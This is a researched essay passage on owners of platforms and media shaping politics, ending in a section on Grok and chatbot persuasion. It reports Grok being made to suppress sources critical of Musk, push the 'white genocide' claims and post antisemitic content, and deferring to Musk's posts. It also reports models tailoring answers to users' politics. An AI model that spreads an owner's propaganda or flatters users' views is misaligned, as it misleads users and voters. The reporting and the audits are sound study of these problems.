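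Meta calls the levy a discriminatory tax and says that publishers post on its platforms voluntarily because doing so brings them readers and advertising revenue (AdNews, *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue*, 2026). This argument has some merit, since publishers suffer when Meta removes them. Meta has also argued that the levy breaks Australia's trade agreement with the United States and could bring an American response (Constantin, *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*, 2026).

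### The longer blackout in Canada

Canada passed a law modeled on Australia's code in June 2023, and Meta began blocking news there that August. Google negotiated an exemption by agreeing to pay Canadian news organizations C$100 million a year. Meta has never paid under the law, and the block is still in place more than three years later. When wildfires forced the evacuation of Yellowknife in the block's first month, the government urged Meta to lift it, but Meta refused. It replied that people could still use official pages and its tool for telling friends they were safe.

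The blackout hurt publishers far more than it hurt Meta. In its first year, Canadian news outlets lost 85% of their engagement (such as likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram, according to the Media Ecosystem Observatory (2024), a Canadian research group. They did not recover this engagement on other networks, so their total on social media fell by 43%. In all, 212 local outlets stopped posting on social media, about 30% of those that had been active there. These figures don't include people who went directly to news sites, so the loss of readers was probably smaller.

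Meta's Canadian users hardly reacted to the block. *When Journalism is Turned Off*, by Parker, Park and colleagues, found that six months into it, about a third of Canadians still said they used Facebook or Instagram to follow politics and current affairs. Users also stayed about as active in political Facebook groups as before. Because users didn't leave in large numbers, Meta lost little by waiting for the government to change its mind.

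*From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* (Geist, 2026) argues that the Canadian government has largely given up on making platforms pay for journalism and culture and now relies on public money, including about C$1.5 billion in its latest budget. In November 2026, Politico cited an unnamed official who said Canada and Meta had nearly reached a deal before trade talks with the United States collapsed in August. Meta would have restored news, sought commercial deals with publishers and paid for two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money, in return for an exemption from the Online News Act. The culture minister called the discussions confidential, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026). MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) objects that Meta would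 again choose which publishers to pay and largely set the price.

Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, said trade talks would "very likely" resolve the dispute (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*). Meta is thus relying on American trade pressure in both countries, which gives Zuckerberg a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Trump, unrelated to elections or American regulation.

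### Pavel Durov's messages to his users

Pavel Durov is the founder and sole owner of Telegram. On May 18, 2025, as Romanians voted in the second round of a presidential election, he told all Telegram users in the country that a Western European government had asked him to "silence conservative voices" and that he had refused. He identified the government only with a baguette emoji, but later accused French intelligence directly. France denied this, and Durov has offered no public proof. Russian officials spread the accusation, according to Meduza's *‘Completely unfounded allegations’* (2025).

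Durov's message did not name a candidate, but it favored George Simion, a hard-right nationalist whose supporters already thought foreign governments were meddling against them. Simion lost by seven points to Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest. A comment from the University of Oxford (2025) called Durov's intervention "ultimately ineffective". No one has measured its effect, but it was certainly too small to change the result. Durov had little to gain commercially in Romania. He had a grievance against France, which had arrested him in August 2024 and was still investigating him over crimes committed on Telegram. But he has also opposed government demands for user data and censorship since he ran a Russian social network more than a decade ago.

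In February 2026, Pavel Durov again used Telegram to oppose legislation, this time in Spain. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez had announced plans to ban children under 16 from social media and to prosecute executives for hate speech on their platforms. The next day, Durov told all Telegram users in Spain that the measures could turn the country into a "surveillance state" because checking ages would require everyone to prove their identity. Elon Musk had also attacked the plan (Laing, 2026, *Telegram’s Durov says proposed Spanish social media restrictions seek to censor critics*). According to Gamereactor, the Spanish government accused Durov of lying and of exploiting his "unrestricted control of the app".

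Durov's worry about age checks is reasonable, and many privacy advocates share it. But the plan also threatened him personally, because it would allow Spain to prosecute executives like him. The government used his message as an argument for its plan, much as the American lawmakers had used TikTok's.

### The case for informing users

Companies usually defend such messages as a way to tell users about laws that will affect them. Uber's passengers might have paid more if Proposition 22 had failed, and people who made a living on TikTok had good reason to want to know that Congress might ban it. Newspapers also campaign against laws that would hurt them, and unions write to their members before elections. Unlike with a secret change to a feed algorithm, everyone can see who sent the messages and the claims in them, and opponents can answer the same day.

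The defense is weaker when the company controls the danger it warns about. Uber warned of job losses that would depend largely on its own decisions, and Facebook created the news shortage it used in its negotiations. Opponents also can't buy the same space. A union could buy a television advertisement against Proposition 22, but it couldn't put a "No" button on the screen drivers needed for work. Regulators could allow the messages but require companies to label them as political advertising and let users dismiss them without taking a side. This would address the objection about pressure on drivers but not the one about unequal access.

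### Why some campaigns worked

The campaigns that won had considerable support outside the company. Wikipedia's editors and thousands of other websites opposed SOPA, and a large bloc in Brazil's Congress opposed the disinformation bill. Few members of Congress had strong feelings about SOPA, so millions of complaints could change their minds. TikTok faced lawmakers in both parties who already considered it a danger. It also mattered who made the decision. California's voters would face higher fares themselves, while members of Congress could vote against TikTok and lose only a little goodwill.

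Withdrawing a service worked when the company lost less than the other side and the law applied only to companies that offered the service. Facebook met both conditions in Australia in 2021. Google did not meet the first, because search was its main business and Microsoft was ready to take its place. The 2026 levy removed the second condition by applying to companies whether or not they offered the service.

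Most of the victories were also temporary. In 2015, Uber added a "de Blasio" view, named after the mayor, to its New York app. It showed passengers the long waits that Uber said his proposed limit on new cars would cause. The city dropped the proposal but adopted a limit three years later. Platforms in Brazil avoided liability for about two years, and Meta avoided Australia's levy for about five. Proposition 22 has lasted longer because the companies wrote the law and made it very hard to amend.

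## News organisations and TikTok under technology owners

Under the 2024 law that TikTok's users had failed to stop, new investors, including Oracle, the software company Larry Ellison co-founded, took over most of the app's American business in January 2026. By then Ellison's family had also bought CBS News, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had owned The Washington Post for more than 12 years. Newspaper and television owners could influence coverage long before the internet, but journalists usually notice when they do and often say so publicly. The public therefore knows more about these owners' decisions at news organizations than about how a feed algorithm works.

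### Bezos and the halted endorsement

Bezos bought the Post in 2013 for $250 million of his own money. Marty Baron, its editor until 2021, has said that Bezos never interfered in its news coverage, and his account is credible because he has since criticized Bezos harshly. Bezos had reason to interfere. During his first term, Trump repeatedly attacked Amazon over the Post's reporting, and in 2019 the Defense Department gave Microsoft a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion that Amazon had expected to win. Amazon sued, alleging improper pressure from Trump, but the department canceled the contract before any court settled the question.

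On October 25, 2024, eleven days before the presidential election, the Post's publisher, Will Lewis, announced that the paper would no longer endorse presidential candidates. Its editorial writers had already drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris, and the Post's own reporters wrote that Bezos had made the decision. On the same day, executives from Blue Origin, Bezos's space company, met Trump in Texas.

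Three days later, Bezos argued in the paper that endorsements change no votes and make readers think a newspaper is biased. He denied any deal with Trump, said he had not known about the Blue Origin meeting beforehand, and wished he had made the change earlier. He conceded that his other businesses made him "not an ideal owner" with regard to the appearance of conflict. His argument against endorsements is reasonable, but he could have made it in any of the previous ten years, and he made it when Trump had an even chance of regaining power over Amazon's and Blue Origin's government contracts.

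More than 300,000 people, over 12% of the Post's digital subscribers, canceled their subscriptions before election day, according to NPR figures cited in *NPR says more than 300,000 Washington Post subscribers cancelled* (Brown, 2026). Two columnists resigned from the paper and three members left its editorial board. Brown asks whether the readers were rejecting neutrality or an owner who seemed to be giving way to Trump. The Los Angeles Times, whose owner also blocked an endorsement of Harris that month, lost thousands of subscribers. Both owners overruled their staff shortly before the election, so comparing the two papers doesn't show which explanation is right.

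### A new line for the opinion pages

In January 2025 the cartoonist Ann Telnaes resigned after the Post rejected her drawing of Bezos and other billionaires kneeling before a statue of Trump. The opinion editor, David Shipley, said he had rejected it only because the paper had just run one column on the subject and planned another. The next month Bezos announced that the opinion pages would run pieces every day supporting "personal liberties and free markets" and leave opposing views to other publications, saying readers could find every other opinion on the internet. Shipley resigned, and NPR reported another 75,000 subscription cancellations within two days. Ruth Marcus, a columnist at the Post for four decades, left in March after Lewis refused to publish her criticism of the policy.

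The Post's new editorial line fits Bezos's own economic views and his companies' interests better than it serves to please Trump, because a newspaper that consistently supported free markets would oppose Trump's tariffs. Amazon made a clearer gesture to Trump when it reportedly paid $40 million for a documentary about Melania Trump. Critics still see the change at the Post as a favor to both business and Trump. Techdirt, a technology blog openly hostile to Bezos, calls the opinion section "pro-corporatist agitprop". It also reports that the Post had to rehire the columnist Karen Attiah in August 2026, after firing her the previous year over social media posts.

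No public evidence shows that Bezos has directed the Post's news reporting. The paper published its investigation of government support for Musk's companies in the same week that Bezos announced the new opinion policy. However, the Post laid off about a third of its staff in February 2026, and Lewis left a few days later. Jeff D'Onofrio, his temporary replacement, got the job permanently in September (Chitwood, 2026, *Washington Post Names Jeff D'Onofrio Publisher and CEO*).

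The Post told the trade magazine Adweek in November that it had lost "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars" over several years but was now close to breaking even, as reported in *The Washington Post nears breakeven after “hundreds and hundreds of millions* (Deck, 2026). The losses began before the canceled endorsement, so Bezos had a business reason for the layoffs. Subscription cancellations made the losses worse but did not make him reverse either decision. A loss of $100 million a year would be about 0.05% of his fortune of more than $200 billion, so subscribers can hurt the newspaper much more easily than they can hurt its owner.

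### The Ellisons and CBS News

Trump sued CBS in 2024 over its editing of a *60 Minutes* interview with Harris. He sought $10 billion in damages, then $20 billion, according to Axios' *Paramount agrees to settle Trump lawsuit for $16 million* (2025). CBS denied wrongdoing, but its parent company, Paramount, settled in July 2025. Paramount's previous owners made that decision while waiting for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to approve the company's sale to Skydance, a film company run by Larry Ellison's son David. The Writers Guild of America East, a union with members at CBS, called the payment an attempt to curry favor.

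To get the deal approved, Skydance told the FCC that it would watch for bias at CBS News and hire an ombudsman to review complaints, according to Fortune (2025). David Ellison also met the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, to assure him that CBS's editorial decisions would reflect Americans' varied political views. Carr openly cited the company's promises as a reason for approving the sale, according to Michigan Public's *Trump administration approves sale of CBS parent company Paramount* (2025).

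Skydance completed the $8 billion purchase that August. It chose Kenneth Weinstein, who had run a conservative think tank, as ombudsman. In October the company bought The Free Press, an opinion and news site critical of the left, for a reported $150 million. David Ellison made the site's founder, Bari Weiss, editor in chief of CBS News.

In December 2025, Weiss pulled a *60 Minutes* report that CBS had already advertised, about Venezuelans whom the Trump administration had sent to a prison in El Salvador. Techdirt's *Bari Weiss Shows Her True Colors, Kills A 60 Minutes Story* (2025) describes the move as protecting the president. Sharyn Alfonsi, the correspondent, told colleagues that the network's lawyers and standards department had cleared the report and that the decision to pull it was political. Weiss said the report needed more work, including a greater effort to get administration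 officials on camera. CBS broadcast it in January with the administration's statements added.

CBS later dismissed Alfonsi, executive producer Tanya Simon and correspondent Cecilia Vega, among others. Scott Pelley, one of the program's best-known correspondents, lost his job after accusing Weiss of "murdering" the program in an argument with its new executive producer, Nick Bilton, according to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta Says He Worries for CNN’s Future at Paramount*. Pelley has also alleged that Weiss interfered in Trump's favor (Balko, 2026, *Scott Pelley Shows How Legacy Media Got It Wrong*). Weiss and CBS deny any bias, according to Michigan Public's *States sue to stop Paramount-Warner Bros blockbuster merger* (2026).

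The appointments, the dismissals and the delayed report are established, but it has not been established whether Weiss acted to help Trump or whether either Ellison asked her to. The audience for the program's season premiere in September 2026 fell by about 21%, according to Raw Story's *Bari Weiss torched as '60 Minutes' premiere hits worst ratings this century* (2026). A single broadcast is weak evidence that viewers objected to the changes, especially as television audiences in general are shrinking.

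### What may happen to CNN

Skydance then sought to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN. The Justice Department cleared the deal in June 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Bonta Calls DOJ’s Statement on Paramount Deal ‘Shameless’* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the department of helping favored companies and pointed to the Ellisons' closeness to Trump. He and 11 other attorneys general sued in July. Their lawsuit, described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit to Block $110 Billion Warner Bros./Paramount Merger* (2026), concerned competition in film and cable television, not the independence of news.

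Some of the states wanted Skydance to sell CNN, but they had to accept less in September. William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, told Columbia Journalism Review that he had pushed for an independent CNN until the last evening (*Done and dusted*). The takeover closed on October 6 for $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion including debt, according to ABC News' *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* (2026).

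The settlement requires a "News Editorial Independence Board" of five working or retired journalists, who will resolve disputes between management and employees at CBS and CNN. No more than two may belong to the same political party. But Skydance's directors, whom David Ellison chairs, will appoint the members and can remove them for cause (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *CNN now has a new owner*). Zuckerberg, by contrast, couldn't dismiss the members of Meta's Oversight Board. Colorado and Washington refused to endorse the part of the settlement that creates the CBS and CNN board. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The CNN “independence board” is a worthless, First Amendment nightmare* calls it a weak half-measure.

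Everything else about CNN under the Ellisons is still prediction. Mark Thompson remains its editor in chief, separate from Weiss, and says he will keep his existing powers. David Ellison said in October that editorial questions were for Thompson and Weiss to answer (Knapp, 2026, *David Ellison Insists Corporate Will Stay Out of Editorial Decisions*). J. Christopher Hamilton of Syracuse University told Grantham-Philips that owners can gradually change a newsroom through budgets and appointments without ordering a story. The company's heavy debt gives it a commercial reason to cut costs, which would make politically motivated cuts hard to recognize. A lawyer for Paramount predicted that the merger would leave CNN financially healthier.

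During the war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said of CNN that "the sooner David Ellison takes over that network, the better". Ellison says he wants to reach the 70% of viewers who are center-left or center-right. He gave nearly $1 million to Joe Biden's reelection effort in 2024, so he is not an obvious Trump loyalist, although his father has long supported Trump. Whatever his beliefs, he had a strong commercial reason to please the government because two of his mergers needed federal approval.

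### TikTok's new American owners

TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, kept 19.9% of the new American company. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX took 15% each, and other investors hold the rest. The new company moderates content for American users and retrains ByteDance's recommendation algorithm on their data. Oracle stores the data and checks the algorithm's security. Larry Ellison owns about 40% of Oracle, but Oracle has only one of the new company's seven board seats, so he has far less control over TikTok than Musk has over X.

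Within days of the handover, users complained that TikTok was hiding videos critical of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Federal agents had just shot and killed a man in Minneapolis. TikTok blamed a power failure at an American data center, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review. Some users probably did see their videos get no views, but either censorship or a power failure could have caused that.

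Michigan Public's report on the states' lawsuit raises a different concern, that the Ellisons could combine data from their media companies and Oracle into a huge record of what people do online. There is no evidence that they have done so.

### An audit in which the unit decides the result

In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) tested whether the app was limiting the reach of one side in disputes over immigration enforcement, Trump, and Israel and the Palestinians. They chose 67 accounts that took a side, from small creators to organizations with millions of followers. Between April 3 and 28, 2026, they recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos, for a total of 556,946 measurements. To compare accounts of different sizes, they divided each video's views by its account's followers.

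Pooling the hourly measurements made it seem that TikTok was suppressing anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos. For videos about Israel and the Palestinians, the test put the probability of so large a gap arising by chance at about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷. Comparing accounts using a single typical value for each raised the probability to 0.81 for that topic and 0.71 for Trump, so chance could easily explain the remaining differences.

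The pooled test goes wrong because it treats every measurement as new evidence. If researchers recorded the views of one popular left-wing account and one unpopular right-wing account each hour for 500 hours, they would have 1,000 measurements, and the left-wing account would have more views in nearly every hour. They would still have compared only two accounts. A video's views in one hour are almost the same as in the next, so Ibrahim and Girmay's 173,050 measurements of relevant videos held about as much information as 960 independent ones. The videos came from only a few dozen accounts, whose popularity can differ for many reasons besides politics.

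The researchers demonstrated the error by randomly assigning the accounts to sides thousands of times. There was then no real political difference to find, but the pooled test still showed one 95% of the time. The account-level test did so about 4% of the time, close to the 5% false-positive rate that researchers normally accept.

The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israel one, and large accounts tend to get fewer views per follower. Pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic. The researchers first recorded the typical pro-Palestinian video within an hour of its posting, but they first recorded the typical pro-Israel video after 128 hours, when it already had many of its views.

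This result is evidence only against very large biases. When each pro-Trump account was paired with each anti-Trump account, the pro-Trump account had more views per follower in about 54% of pairs. With just 31 accounts in the comparison, the true figure could be as high as about 75%, which would be a serious advantage. Only 11 accounts posted enough about immigration enforcement to be included, too few to test the complaint users had made in January. The audit also has no data from before the change of ownership, so it can't show whether the new owners changed anything.

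Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos got more likes, shares and saves per view, which Ibrahim and Girmay think probably reflects more enthusiastic audiences. But if TikTok's algorithm promotes videos that get such reactions, these might have been expected to reach more people, so their equal reach does not prove that TikTok treated them equally. An earlier audit by Ibrahim and other colleagues found that TikTok favored Republican content during the 2024 election, when ByteDance still controlled the American app. As at Twitter, a rightward tilt now would not by itself show that the new owners had caused it.

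### New owners, coverage and votes

Better evidence about changes of ownership comes from television. In *Local News and National Politics* (2019), Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain studied Sinclair, a broadcasting company with conservative owners that bought several local American stations in 2017. They analyzed transcripts from 743 stations and compared the ones Sinclair bought with others in the same cities, which had the same local events to cover and similar viewers. After the purchase, Sinclair's new stations spent about 25% more time on national politics and about 10% less on local politics. Their language also moved to the right by about one standard deviation, measured across stations. The stations lost a few viewers relative to their competitors, so Sinclair was probably not just giving audiences what they wanted.

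Silvio Berlusconi's commercial television channels reached some Italian towns several years before others in the early 1980s, partly because hills blocked the signal. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared otherwise similar towns with stronger and weaker reception. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party did about one percentage point better where people had received the channels early, and the advantage lasted for five elections. The channels had shown almost no news in those early years. The study found that people who grew up with them later did worse on reading and arithmetic tests and took less part in civic life, which may have made them more receptive to a populist. Older viewers became loyal and kept watching after the channels introduced news programs that favored Berlusconi.

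The Sinclair study applies fairly directly to CBS and CNN because it shows that a new owner can quickly change television news, even if doing so loses some viewers. National networks face more scrutiny than local stations, though, and their journalists have more opportunity to complain publicly. The Italian result is harder to apply because Berlusconi was himself the candidate, his viewers had few other channels, and the effect took a decade to appear in elections.

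Both findings apply less well to TikTok, because a platform's owner mostly has to work with what users post, whereas a station's owner can hire presenters and choose the stories. But a platform's owner could also show different videos to different voters, which transcripts would not reveal. The experiment on X showed that a feed can change opinions within weeks, but it did not measure votes. Researchers could adapt the Sinclair design by comparing what TikTok shows similar test accounts in the United States and in Britain, where ByteDance still runs the app. They would need recordings from before January 2026 to know which differences are new.

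## Grok and its owner's political views

A chatbot's developer shapes the text itself, unlike a social network's owner. Elon Musk has tried to change a chatbot's politics more openly than any other head of an AI company. People can use xAI's chatbot, Grok, in an app or by mentioning it in a post on X, where its replies are public. Musk promoted Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative to rivals he called "woke".

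### Three ways to change a chatbot's politics

A developer can influence a chatbot's political answers through its training, its system prompt or the sources it searches.

A model first learns to predict what comes next in huge collections of text. People then rank its answers to the same questions, and the developer adjusts it to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, points out that the ranking rules involve political judgments, such as which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. According to Business Insider, the workers who prepared Grok's training data had internal written instructions to mark examples of "woke ideology". Outsiders seldom see such instructions, so they must usually infer the effects of training from the finished model's answers.

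The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot and users normally do not see. A developer can rewrite it in minutes and change the answers everyone gets. Outsiders can read it if the company publishes it or the chatbot repeats it on request, though they cannot be sure they have the whole text.

Many chatbots also search the web before they respond, and the pages they find affect the answer. Users can often see the links and sometimes the search terms, but not why the software chose them.

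### An instruction to protect Musk and Trump

In February 2025, X users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said the employee had acted without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

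Babuschkin thought the episode showed the value of letting users read the prompt, and users did catch the change quickly. But by his own account, a single employee could censor Grok's answers without approval. Because the change needed only one person, other employees had no chance to refuse to take part.

### The claims about South Africa

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed Grok's instructions again. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, video games and a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. The replies were so similar that she concluded someone had "hard-coded" them.

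The replies had apparently stopped spreading by the next day. That night, according to Newsday (2025), xAI said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the employee. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often made similar claims, and the Trump administration had just brought a group of white South Africans to the United States as refugees. No public evidence shows that Musk ordered the change to Grok's instructions, and an employee may have made it to please him. Users noticed because Grok brought up South Africa even in answers to unrelated questions. If the instruction had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

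### The antisemitic posts of July

Musk was still unhappy with Grok, which he said was "parroting legacy media". On July 4 he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. That weekend, according to PolitiFact, xAI added instructions to assume that media viewpoints were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Users soon noticed a shift to the right. Fortune (2025) reports that in one reply, Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

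On July 8, Grok posted praise for Adolf Hitler and antisemitic conspiracy theories on X. xAI froze Grok's account that evening, though people could still use the chatbot privately. Four days later, according to Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, xAI apologized and this time blamed a faulty update rather than an employee. The update, which was active for 16 hours, had told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". xAI said these instructions had made Grok imitate extremist users.

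The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the sentence about political correctness did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. He explains in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that xAI updated the public copy by hand. xAI's promise of transparency had therefore failed within two months. Grok's praise of Hitler embarrassed the company, and Musk almost certainly did not want it. More likely, xAI tried to make Grok less "woke" and could not predict the result.

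### A model that looked up Musk's opinions

xAI released its next model, Grok 4, a day after the antisemitic posts. Users discovered that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, with a one-word answer. The steps displayed on his screen included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and the answer was "Israel".

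Willison found nothing about Musk in Grok's system prompt. His best guess was that Grok had information that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, so it used Musk's opinions when asked for its own. When he instead asked whom "one" should support, Grok produced a long comparison of both sides. AFP saw Grok check Musk's posts before answering a question about New York's mayoral election, but found that in most cases it did not refer to Musk.

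xAI gave much the same explanation as Willison on July 15, four days after his post. It added an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The company blamed no one, and perhaps no one had intended the behavior. If so, an owner's opinions can influence a model without an order that employees could refuse or investigators could find.

### What Musk's corrections changed

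Musk's posts provide the best evidence that he influenced Grok's politics. In July 2025, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's main concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

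The New York Times tested whether such corrections had a wider effect. It asked Grok 41 political questions from a University of Chicago survey organization, using system prompts from different dates to recreate earlier versions (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By July 11, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (FlowingData, 2025). Musk could therefore change Grok's politics quickly, but he could not control the direction of every change.

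Musk blamed the training data. According to Maginative, he wrote that the internet held a "vast mountain" of left-wing material and much less from the right. This is plausibly at least part of the explanation, because other companies' models also lean left.

### Grok compared with other models

In a study described by Stanford's business school, more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers that 24 AI models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions. The models had all been released by late summer 2025. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned left, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. A co-author writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that people judged Grok the most left-wing of all. Musk therefore had some reason to complain about his company's model.

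Tests since then mostly place Grok to the right of its main rivals, but they differ on which side of the center it falls. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, while Grok averaged about −8, and its answers varied so much that its true average could easily be zero. The Washington Post ran its own test that June (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). According to The Decoder, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the test, but gave left-leaning ones more often. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left-leaning side in 43% of its answers and both sides in the rest. Even a model from Gab, a right-wing social network, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

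A model can also treat users differently in ways that averages don't show. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six companies' models. The imaginary users first revealed their political views in small talk, then asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal. On abortion, Grok took no position in 85% of its answers. When it did, its answers averaged about 4 for strong liberals and almost 0 for strong conservatives, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position, and averaged 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives but only 3% of its answers to everyone else. Timoneda also found that Grok 4.3 still adapted to conservatives' views on abortion, as the older Grok 3 had, but no longer adapted to liberals' views.

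Just before the 2026 midterm elections, Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races. It asked each model three times per race, allowed web searches and told the models not to hedge. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that, among answers naming a major-party candidate, Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 (92%) and GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 (97%). Grok declined to choose 375 times and GPT 313 times.

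Grok's choices may depend heavily on its searches. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in 23%. When Convovo turned off search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok declined to choose a candidate all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. But this test changed two things at once, so it does not prove that searching caused the difference.

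OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the developer interface and had demanded a choice. Both companies' consumer apps refused to answer the same question. OpenAI said ChatGPT was objective by default and should not be biased in any political direction, according to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*. Parikh replied that simple tricks got similar recommendations from the apps, and that the same leanings could affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most.

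Anthropic also says it trains Claude to be even-handed, and in November 2025 it published a test in which models argue for opposing political positions. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*. A model can do well on such a test and still lean one way when it gives its own opinion. An xAI spokesperson, by contrast, told Fox News in 2026 that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence".

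Other models lean left, and this deserves as much attention as Grok's changes. But the lean can come from training data and from the preferences of the people who rank answers, without anyone ordering it. No public evidence shows that the heads of OpenAI or Anthropic asked for particular political answers, as Musk did.

### Grokipedia

Musk used Grok to build an alternative to Wikipedia, which he had called "Wokepedia". xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, all produced by Grok. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56% of the articles it examined were close adaptations of Wikipedia's. Across the whole site, Grokipedia cited twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but a larger share of them were unreliable. It cited the Nazi website Stormfront 42 times, while Wikipedia did not cite it.

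*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four AI models to rate both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 government ministers and other officials from around the world. The models judged Grokipedia's articles biased 39% of the time and Wikipedia's 30%. Grokipedia was particularly favorable to politicians on the economic right, while Wikipedia favored social liberals. Grok, one of the four models, also rated Grokipedia as more biased, though by a smaller margin than the others did.

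*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared American politicians' biographies on Grokipedia and Wikipedia, using software to estimate whether each sentence's author seemed to support conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, while Democrats' biographies were almost evenly split.

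Koch and Posztos then compared the difference with politicians' voting records in Congress, using a score that runs from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). In November, the gap between the encyclopedias was 0.067 plus 0.227 times the politician's score. That is practically zero for a moderately liberal politician (−0.3), 0.18 to the right for a conservative (+0.5), and 0.09 to the left for a very liberal politician (−0.7). Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' positions in both directions, on top of a general shift to the right. One possible reason is that Grok writes about politicians as their supporters would. However, the study's software can't reliably distinguish praising a position from describing it, so part of the pattern may be more detail about what politicians believe.

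Far fewer people read Grokipedia than Wikipedia, but other AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026. Its slant can therefore reach people who have never visited the site.

### How well chatbots persuade voters

Two large sets of experiments published in late 2025 showed that chatbots can change political opinions in a short conversation. In the larger one, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults. Each participant discussed a political issue for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than reading a message it had written, a difference of 2.94 percentage points. This implies that the message moved opinions by about 7 points (2.94 ÷ 0.41) and the conversation by about 10. A month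 later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues studied persuasion about candidates rather than issues. Their American experiment involved more than 2,300 people about two months before the 2024 election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Effects in Canada and Poland were about 10 points, perhaps because people there had heard less about the candidates. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with chatbots also affected behaviour, raising the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points.

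In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss an assigned political subject with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Ordinary users can change the subject or leave. An owner who wanted to influence them secretly would have to wait for them to raise the subject or risk the kind of exposure that followed Grok's remarks about South Africa.

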